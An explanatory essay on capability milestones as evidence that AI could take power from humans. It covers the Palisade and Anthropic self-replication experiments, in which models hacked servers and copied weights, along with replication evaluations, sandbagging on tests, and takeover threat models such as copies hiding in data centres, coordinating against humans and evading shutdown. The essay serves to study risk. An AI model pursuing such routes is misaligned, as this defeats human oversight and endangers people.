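# Capability milestones as evidence that AI could take power from humans

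## Capability milestones and what they are meant to indicate

In the debate over AI risk, a capability milestone is a specified achievement by an AI system that an observer could judge reached or not reached. Examples include an AI agent finishing a job that would take a skilled person a month, or breaking into a company's network. People who disagree about whether AI could take power from humans often name milestones that might settle their disagreement, or at least narrow it. Whether milestones can do that depends on how well they indicate the ability to take power, which nobody can test directly.

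Self-replication, in which an AI model copies itself to another computer and runs there, is among the most discussed of these milestones. In May 2026 a group at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, announced that models had done this in a test. In the test, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a language model started with one written instruction and a computer to work from. It had to find a flaw in a website on a second computer, use it to steal login details, and log in. It then had to copy over its own weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and the software that lets it act, and start the copy running. Several models managed this, and in some runs the copy then attacked another computer.

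Air and colleagues end their paper with the sentence "Autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical." They worry that an agent that spreads by itself would be hard to contain, because someone would have to disable every copy. Outside specialists interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw a standard network break-in with a language model performing the steps. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and directed them at machines with deliberate vulnerabilities. One specialist called the result "more a worm with a planner attached", a worm being a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer.

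The same disagreement arose in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own research on self-replication using small models and cheap devices. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's warning that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports the software executive Gregory Kurtzer's reply that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed, since the target machines required no password. Critics of the Palisade test mostly accept that the models did what the researchers described, but they dispute what it is evidence of. Even they see it as a warning about where cybercrime is heading.

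### Takeover, proxies and resolvable milestones

*AI takeover* means AI systems gaining decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) limits the term to cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves, or where the world grows too complex for humans to steer. *Takeover capability* is a system's ability to take over if it tried, whether or not it ever would.

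Official documents mostly use a wider term, *loss of control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, applies it to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to comply with EU law, defines it more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A small model that copies itself between neglected television boxes could meet the European definition without having power over anyone. Evidence about loss of control is therefore not necessarily evidence about takeover, although much of the research relevant to takeover is about loss of control.

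Researchers cannot measure an AI system's ability to take power by letting it try, so they have to use a *proxy*, something they can measure instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists replication and resistance to shutdown as "precursor capabilities", which assessors can track in place of loss of control itself. A milestone is a threshold set on such a proxy.

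A milestone is *resolvable* if people who disagree about AI risk would still agree on whether it had happened. "An AI model copies itself to another computer" is not resolvable, because it doesn't specify what access the model starts with, whose weights it copies or what the copy must be able to do. Other researchers had already shown self-copying in 2025 with models that started with access to the second computer, and Palisade's claim to be first rests on the model having to break in. Palisade also tested Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights and instead copied those of Qwen, a freely downloadable model. People could disagree about whether those models copied themselves. Palisade also counted a run as successful once the copy answered queries, whether or not the copy could go on to attack anything.

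### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Air and colleagues state that they measured *capability*, which is whether a system can replicate if it tries. *Propensity* is whether it would try. *Opportunity* includes the tools, computing power and other machines it can access, and how closely anyone is watching it.

Most of the field distinguishes between what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow it to do, though the names vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats all three as conditions that must be present before loss of control can occur, and traces the disagreement among experts to all three. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The European Commission lists self-replication as a capability, power-seeking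 as a propensity, and access to critical infrastructure and the level of human oversight as "affordances".

Nearly all proposed milestones concern capability, so reaching one can show at most that a single condition for a takeover is closer to being met. It doesn't show whether a system would try to take over, and a capable system with no tendency to try is a very different problem from one that would try at the first chance.

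Capability is harder to separate from opportunity than from propensity, because what a system can do always depends on its starting position. Palisade's models needed a command line, a reachable server with suitable graphics processors and the address of a target, and the researchers supplied all of them. An AI agent that already runs a bank's payments starts from a better position than an equally able agent in a sealed laboratory.

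### How a test of an AI agent works

Testing for replication began in 2023 with the group ARC Evals, now called METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined how close agents built on GPT-4 and Claude were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". They defined this as an agent's ability to make money, turn money into computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself there, and change approach when a strategy fails. They chose these abilities because once a system can multiply outside human control, anyone assessing the danger has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might accomplish if they ran for years.

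AI developers wrote the same idea into their safety policies. Anthropic made autonomous replication a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which extra safeguards are required, and OpenAI listed it among the abilities it would track. Air and colleagues recount that both companies have since demoted it: Anthropic first turned it into a checkpoint and then removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Lawmakers took up the broader concept of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify and report.

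The tests follow a common pattern. A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an *agent*, testers write a program called scaffolding, which sends the model a goal ("Set up a Bitcoin wallet") and a list of available actions. The model writes its reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffolding carries out the action, usually on an isolated computer, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The loop runs until the model's output states that the task is finished or the testers conclude that the model is stuck.

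Kinniment and colleagues set their agents twelve tasks. Each came with instructions for the model and further instructions for the people who prepared the computer, watched the run and scored it. One task was to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email. The student was real and had agreed to take part, and a human overseer was to intercept every email and play the student's side of the exchange. A person marked each run complete, partially complete or not complete. On a task that asked for the ten most-read BBC articles, for example, an agent got partial credit for any correct titles from the BBC's news page. Palisade scored its runs in finer detail, logging eight steps, from finding the website to running a copy that answers queries, so that a reader can see where each run failed.

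Models sometimes refuse such work. When that happened in the 2023 tests, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the model agreed to plan the job, then let the model continue. Palisade left refusals out of its main success rates. Both choices make sense for measuring capability, but they remove much of what the tests might have shown about propensity.

A score depends on the scaffolding, tools and prompt as well as the model. It also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Too little effort produces a score that is too low. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on the risk from a model, because further training or better scaffolding could turn the same model into a more capable agent. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task under the tested conditions, while a failure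 may show only that the testers did not find a way to get the model to do it.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks easier than real replication, reasoning that any agent able to replicate in the real world would pass most or all of them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach in RepliBench, which breaks replication into component tasks and uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. Such tests are much better at ruling out an ability than at showing that a model has it. If a model fails a necessary component despite thorough elicitation, it cannot replicate, but a model may pass every component separately and still be unable to combine them.

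### What a good score is worth

Driving tests illustrate the two main ways in which a score can mislead. Someone who has never driven can get full marks on a written test about road signs. As a measure of driving, the written test lacks *construct validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. A road test does measure driving, but a candidate who passes on dry, quiet streets with an examiner in the next seat may still crash on an icy motorway at night. The road test lacks *external validity* to the extent that its results don't carry over to other conditions.

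Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, put both questions to studies of loss of control. They add a third, content validity, which is whether a test covers the full scope of an ability. (A driving test with no reversing in it would not.)

The Palisade experiment has fairly good construct validity, at least for replication in the narrow sense, because a working copy on a new machine is replication. Its weak point is external validity, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. Each target website had one easy flaw, lacked the defences a company would normally run, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also gave the agent its target. On the open internet, it would have to find a vulnerable machine powerful enough to run it, which they think is probably the main obstacle.

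European policy asks developers to account for such gaps. Under the European Commission's definition, a test has external validity if its results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment", and developers may show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. Uuk and colleagues suspect, however, that no responsible researcher can reach high external validity for the most dangerous abilities. For example, proving that a model can spread across the real internet would require letting it do so. They add that weak evidence of this kind is not evidence of low risk.

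### How a milestone can fail as a proxy

An AI system could reach a milestone without being able to take power from humans, and replication could easily be an example. Worms without AI have spread across the world's computers for decades, at great expense to their victims, and none has taken power from anyone. An AI worm would be more adaptable, but it would still need some way to use many infected machines to gain control over people.

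AI systems may also become capable of taking power without any test showing that they have reached the milestone. Testers may underrate a model because they elicited its capabilities poorly, or because the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed, a behaviour that the European Commission includes in its definition of deception. Test results may also describe older models. The evidence that Uuk and colleagues reviewed in 2026 came from models available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation behind. A system might also gain power without the capability that the milestone measures, such as the ability to copy itself. Bales describes a future in which AI systems are powerful partly because people have built them into armies and economies.

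One objection to citing milestones as evidence is that optimists and pessimists about AI risk expect many of the same ones. Reaching a milestone should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives a 10% chance to the view that AI will be capable of takeover within a decade. They expect some milestone with 95% probability if that view is right and 85% if it is wrong. Seeing the milestone reached should raise their estimate from 10% to about 11%. If the second figure were 20% instead of 85%, it should raise their estimate to about 35%. The date can matter more than the milestone itself, since two people may both expect it but disagree by ten years about when it will happen.

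The other objection, which generalises the complaint about Palisade's experiment, is that success in a controlled setting is poor evidence of power in the world, where defenders respond and people can cut off money or electricity. Better tests might partly answer this objection, but they would not answer the first, because a milestone that everyone already expected will change few minds however realistic the test.

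## What taking power from humans would require

Whether a milestone is evidence of takeover capability depends on what a takeover would involve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven relevant abilities for an AI: pursuing plans autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what people think, recognising its own situation, evading oversight, persuading people and replicating itself. Uuk and colleagues' list of eight properties partly overlaps with this one, but they do not model how the properties work together. Neither list explains how the abilities would give an AI control over people, and experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Several writers have tried to explain this, but they disagree about which abilities matter most.

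### Outnumbering humanity

Early arguments about takeover usually involved a single AI system far more intelligent than any human, able to outplan governments and invent new weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues on his blog Cold Takes that many AI systems of roughly human ability would be enough to take over.

Karnofsky begins with an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could run many copies. In his example, training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore provide 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population.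 The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky also assumes that they coordinate against humanity and can secure somewhere safe from shutdown. He concludes that they could win if all this holds.

The numbers are rough, and they hold only if someone can afford to run the copies. A commenter pointed out that a developer might spend its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that a system that had been shown to work would attract at least as much money as was spent on training it, which seems likely if the system can do paid work.

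The premise that AI systems could avoid being shut down is harder to defend, since people could switch off the data centres. Karnofsky answers that AI systems could set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment undisturbed. They might persuade or threaten people into renting one for them, or hide inside a company's own data centre by making its computers appear to be doing ordinary work. From either place, they could accumulate money, allies and weapons until governments hesitated to attack.

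Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would coordinate with each other, but doesn't argue for it. A commenter suggested that even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between AI systems that pursue their goals relentlessly. He thinks that systems trained in similar ways would probably have more in common with each other than with humans, but admits that this isn't clear.

Self-replication matters less to this argument if AI is in use throughout the economy, because humans will already have made the copies. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people run very few human-level AIs but leave plenty of computing power available to rent or steal. Palisade's experiment is much more relevant to that world, because a hostile AI would have to break into servers, copy itself and recruit helpers.

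### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer in a takeover. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning they can make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. In *incapacitation*, people lose the means to build good lives, such as food, shelter and social ties. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses influence over the direction of civilisation. One can happen without the others. If humans kept the Earth and lived well on it while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, humanity would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

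AI could gain power without humans losing it. Bales distinguishes power over someone, which always has a loser, from power to do things, which can grow without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes richer and more influential while patients become healthier. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, and further premises are needed to conclude that humans would be disempowered.

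AI systems might control people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. They would have to be strong enough to control humans but still weak enough to need human work or fear human resistance, a range Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Force would also have to serve them better than trade, even though war harms even the winner. Alternatively, they might take the resources people live on. This wouldn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it would require goals that no amount of resources could satisfy.

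Bales ends with ten claims that the case for disempowerment relies on, though not all of them need to be true. He finds the case relatively strong if AI systems become radically more capable than humans and seek power without limit. But he considers the existing arguments for these extreme assumptions speculative, and the case for radical disempowerment is much weaker without them. Only one of the ten claims, that some AI systems will be substantially more capable than humans at relevant tasks, is directly about capability. The others concern matters such as the systems' goals, how many systems there are and how much power people give them.

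### Superhuman strategists

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post from February 2025, tries to identify the ability that matters most. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of leading chief executives, generals and politicians, such as predicting how people and organisations will behave, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years while adapting to events. Such an agent could be bad at many other things, such as solving a Rubik's Cube, because it could pay someone else to do them.

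The author expects AI agents to threaten humanity's survival soon after they match humans at strategy, but not before. This is compatible with Karnofsky's argument, because a huge group of human-level AIs might outmanoeuvre any human organisation even if no single AI could.

One reader objected that an agent on a laptop with little money would be no danger, however good its plans. The author answered that such an agent wouldn't qualify, because the definition of strategic ability includes having the resources to act. The definition therefore covers opportunity as well as capability, so a test in a sealed laboratory could not show that an AI meets it, though games and simulations can measure some of the skills involved. The author concedes that the concept is as vague as other milestones, and there is not yet a clear way to decide whether an AI has reached it.

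### Doing without human labour

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines her milestones by what would happen to an industry's output if all its human workers disappeared. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that output would fall to zero in every major industry today, however much machinery the industry uses. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could keep producing something without people, even very slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left, as in chess, where computers already play better without a human partner.

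Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI, for a total of six milestones. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and wouldn't be shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years. It would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects supremacy within a year after that. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from very little data, and automating production would then mainly require building and deploying enough robots. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they tried.

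Outsiders would find some of these milestones hard to observe. As Cotra notes, no company would hand its research to AI systems that could only just manage it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a related milestone, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build more robots. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves. As Cotra acknowledges, controlling humanity is less demanding, because AI systems could rule while people still did some of the physical work.

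Cotra debates the timing with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. He points out that robots still handle objects clumsily and break down too often. Six years earlier he had reported on a pavement delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere, and it still hasn't. Chip factories also rely on knowledge that their workers have never written down. He thinks that if those workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind.

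Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) treats manufacturing as a separate constraint, because even if robots could already do most manual work, more would have to be built.

The debate also produced an idea for an earlier milestone, the number of people needed to keep AI running. Cotra guesses that it is now tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, AI systems could rely on a small group of willing or coerced people. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because mines, forests and cables are spread across the world and each needs someone nearby. Cotra wants somebody to work out the number and track it. Tracking it would probably be more useful than waiting for full self-sufficiency, which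 she calls a late milestone.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to inferring what AI could control directly from what it can do. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), they define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Unlike capability, which is a property of the system, power depends on the environment in which people let the system operate.

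They illustrate this with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It includes both skills, such as proving unsolved theorems, and things that people would have to allow, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Because people can withhold that permission however skilled the AI is, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a capability threshold beyond which humans lose control. They expect companies to have commercial reasons to keep AI under supervision, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary. A later guide from AI as Normal Technology adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Gaining a useful role in an organisation also takes time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual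 cases by doing real work there.

The distinction is useful, but some capabilities help an AI gain power. An AI that can break into a bank or talk an employee out of a password can get access that nobody meant to give it. People may also give AI access willingly. Karnofsky expects them to put AI in charge of robots, company decisions and perhaps weapons because it will be profitable. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI systems would be enough without also giving them the right goals. Much of this disagreement is about how companies and governments will behave, and tests of AI models provide little evidence about that.

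### Losing control without a takeover attempt

People could also lose power gradually, without any AI system trying to take it. In this scenario, known as *gradual disempowerment*, AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government. Institutions have served human interests partly because they depended on people to work, buy things and take part. As that dependence fades, votes and consumer choices have less influence. Wealth that no longer depends on human workers shapes politics and culture, which speed up the change until people can no longer reverse it.

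None of this requires hacking, self-replication or hostile goals. It falls outside Bales's definition of takeover because no AI seizes anything, but humanity could still end up disenfranchised in his sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such cases "passive" loss of control, as opposed to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive cases from their assessment. People give the power away themselves in these cases, so their ability to decide how much power AI gets, which Kapoor and Narayanan find reassuring, does not protect them.

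Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when something threatens them. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and describe a slide into catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition or conflict. Jedlička adds that people may react before the technology arrives, because they act on what they expect. A bank, for example, can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable. But opposition can fail, and Jedlička concludes only that more futures are possible than these scenarios allow.

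### Defenders have AI too

The capabilities an AI would need to take over depend on what its opponents can do. Bales notes that people would fight back using AI systems under their control, and that even weaker systems could help close the gap. A commenter on the "strategically superhuman" proposal asked whether humans equipped with AI count as humans. If they do, the threshold rises as AI improves, and AI might never reach it. The author accepted this possibility but expected AI systems to be able to copy most of the advantages people gained. Karnofsky worries that the defending systems might change sides. If AI systems share goals that humans don't, and are willing to cooperate, having many of them under different people's control offers little protection.

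The meaning of a fixed milestone can therefore change over time. An AI that can break into a typical company's network is a serious threat if the company's defences are a year old, but much less of one if the company has already used a similar AI to find and fix the same flaws.

### All of the abilities or any one of them

Suppose five abilities matter for a takeover, and AI has an independent 50% chance of gaining each by some date. If a takeover needs all five, the chance that AI can take over by then is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Two people who agree on the chance of each ability could therefore give very different estimates of the danger, because they disagree about how many abilities a takeover needs.

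The arguments above mostly fall between these extremes, since there are several routes and each needs several abilities. For example, if two routes each need three abilities, and AI has an independent 50% chance of having each of the six, the chance that it can take at least one route is about 23%.

The five abilities are probably not independent, however. A better general-purpose model is likely to be better at hacking, planning and persuasion. One ability can also provide another. For example, an AI that can break into servers doesn't need money to rent them. If the five abilities always arrived together, the chance would be 50% whether a takeover needed all of them or only one. Correlation therefore pulls both the 3% and the 97% towards 50%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capabilities may interact in ways that researchers don't yet understand, which makes it hard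 to tell when a system has crossed a danger threshold.

If a route to taking power requires several abilities, the most informative milestone is the one for the ability AI gains last. In Karnofsky's argument, that could easily be coordination or a safe headquarters, and neither has a standard milestone. Each route in the table below requires most or all of its components, but AI would need only one of the routes.

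| Route | Component | Milestone usually offered |
|---|---|---|
| Many human-level AIs outnumber people | Doing any job that a remote worker can do | Finishing month-long tasks |
| | Coordinating with other AIs against humans | None |
| | Holding a base safe from shutdown | None (self-replication covers only part of this) |
| | Recruiting human allies | Changing people's minds in experiments |
| | Gaining enough military strength | None |
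| A single AI escapes and multiplies | Breaking into servers | Breaking into a company's network |
| | Copying itself and keeping the copies running | Autonomous replication |
| | Paying for computing power | Earning money without human help |
| | Recruiting human allies | Changing people's minds in experiments |
| A strategically superhuman agent | Predicting people and organisations | Winning strategy games against people |
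| | Persuading people and building coalitions | Changing voters' minds (none for coalitions) |
| | Planning and gathering resources over years | Running a business profitably |
| AI automates its own research, then its production | Doing AI research without humans | Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research |
| | Running mines, chip factories and power stations | Adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI production; self-sufficient AI |
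| | Having enough robots | None (robot output can be counted, but it is not an AI ability) |
| Gradual disempowerment | Doing most work better or more cheaply than people | Outperforming humans at most paid work |
| | Institutions no longer needing people | None |
| | People failing to reverse the change | None |

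## Forecasting studies of which milestones would change minds

People who disagree about AI risk can say in advance how much a given milestone would change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people with sharply different views to do this in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an *adversarial collaboration*, because people on opposite sides worked together to find evidence that might settle their dispute.

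Eleven participants were sceptics, who in an earlier tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of them were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved this second group.

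Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants had about ten minutes for most questions and about an hour for four. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would then put the risk. The organisers used these answers to calculate how high participants would put the risk after a "no".

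Participants estimated the risk of an *existential catastrophe* caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited policymakers' response to AI that spring rather than the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. A later version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

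### Measuring what an answer is worth

*Value of information* is how far a person expects the answer to one question to shift their forecast on another. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 20%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent. Because the expected rise and fall cancel out, a useful measure has to count movement in either direction.

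The institute's measure uses a logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. When an estimate moves from q to p, the expected improvement in the score, judged by the new estimate, is

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

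P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

In base-10 logarithms, a "yes" is worth 0.00797 to Alice and a "no" is worth 0.00267. The value of the question is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

That number means little without a maximum to compare it with. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so the question offers about 2% of the most she could learn. This percentage is also fairer for comparing the two groups, because a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% is already nearly certain and would gain only 0.0034 even from knowing the outcome.

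*Value of discrimination* is how far two people expect the answer to narrow their disagreement. The institute measures their disagreement by adding D in both directions, where D is what one person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. It then subtracts the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer. The question is a *convergent* crux if the result is positive and a *divergent* one if it is negative. The two people usually also disagree about the chance of a "yes", so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

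The participants found nothing close to an ideal convergent crux. In such a crux, one person might be 99% sure that human-level AI is coming and put the risk of catastrophe at 60%. Another might give human-level AI a 1% chance and catastrophe 1%, but agree that the risk would be 60% if such AI arrived. Their disagreement scores 1.28 now, and would score zero if human-level AI arrived and about 1.5 if it didn't. Their odds on its arrival, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, average to even, so they can expect the score to fall by about 0.5.

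### Milestones that both sides expected

Readers can use the forecasts to check the objection that optimists and pessimists expect the same milestones. The table gives each group's median forecast for eight of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
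| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a breach kills or injures 100 people | 20% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| A leading model shows it can keep deceiving human experts | 15% | 5% | 18% / 21.33% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
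| AI writes better AI-writing software and deploys it, both unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.71% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences an election result | 2% | 0.3% | 20% / 20.9% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Testers conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.78% | 1% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's answers would be. Each group had only eleven people, and when the organisers resampled the answers, they found that much of the ranking of questions could be due to chance. Thinking time also mattered. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters by 2030 would put the risk at 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%.

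The objection is mostly wrong about what people predicted for 2030, although the coding question fits it almost perfectly. Both groups thought a "yes" to that question likely, and the median sceptic's estimate would be the same whatever the answer. But it was the only one of the 37 questions on which both groups put the chance of a "yes" clearly above 50%. On most of the others, both groups expected a "no", and the concerned group usually thought a "yes" more likely than the sceptics did.

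More often, sceptics considered a milestone irrelevant. They gave AI only a 20% chance of solving one of the mathematical problems, but a solution would have moved the median sceptic only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six questions had no value to the median participant in either group. One was about AI systems writing published review articles and best-selling apps, and another was about the American economy growing by 4% a year.

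The objection is stronger over a longer period. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They therefore barely disagreed about the largest capability milestone considered. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, or thought AI would need much better physical abilities before it could do severe harm. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

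People can also consider a milestone very important but disagree about what it means. One question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, and it was the study's most informative question for the concerned group. Yet ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. If it happened, one participant, given the pseudonym Vincent, would put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, because AI able to transform an economy could probably do terrible harm. Another, Stella, would put it at 1%. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so Stella thought a "yes" would show that people could manage very capable systems.

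### The replication question

The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". Models had to demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or close simulations, and the testers would decide what counted as effective. It is debatable whether the replication tests of 2026 meet these criteria.

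On this question the groups did disagree about the likely outcome, with the concerned group putting the chance of a "yes" at 25% and the sceptics at 1%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Counting both its ten-minute and hour-long versions, this question would reduce disagreement the most in 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

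Even so, it would be expected to reduce disagreement by only about 5% for the median pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael. Blake started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the milestone arrived, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Combining their odds gives the milestone a 22% chance of arriving, so the expected gap is about one point smaller than the current one.

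Part of the reason is arithmetical. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, so sceptics had to expect small updates from almost any question. But a "yes" would be an event they had thought very unlikely, so their actual update could be much larger than the one they expected.

The concerned group thought a "yes" 25 times as likely as the sceptics did. After a "yes", someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this question should be 96% confident that the concerned group's forecast was the better one. After a "no", they should favour the sceptics, but with only 57% confidence, because the concerned group had also thought a "no" more likely than a "yes".

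The sceptics' views on catastrophe would move much less. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten but is still far below the concerned group. In the ten-minute version of the question, the median sceptic would have gone only to 0.25%. A "yes" would therefore be strong evidence about which group had better foreseen AI's abilities, but it would leave most of the dispute about catastrophe unresolved.

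Sceptics can defend this by pointing out that they often described extinction as requiring a long series of events, and an AI that can replicate accounts for only one or two of them. Killing everyone would still be hard, and people would respond to the threat. But if sceptics had just been badly wrong about AI's abilities, they would also have some reason to trust their opponents more on related questions, and it isn't clear that the sceptics' 1% allows for that. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much weight to give a group's views about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030.

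### Different events behind the same answer

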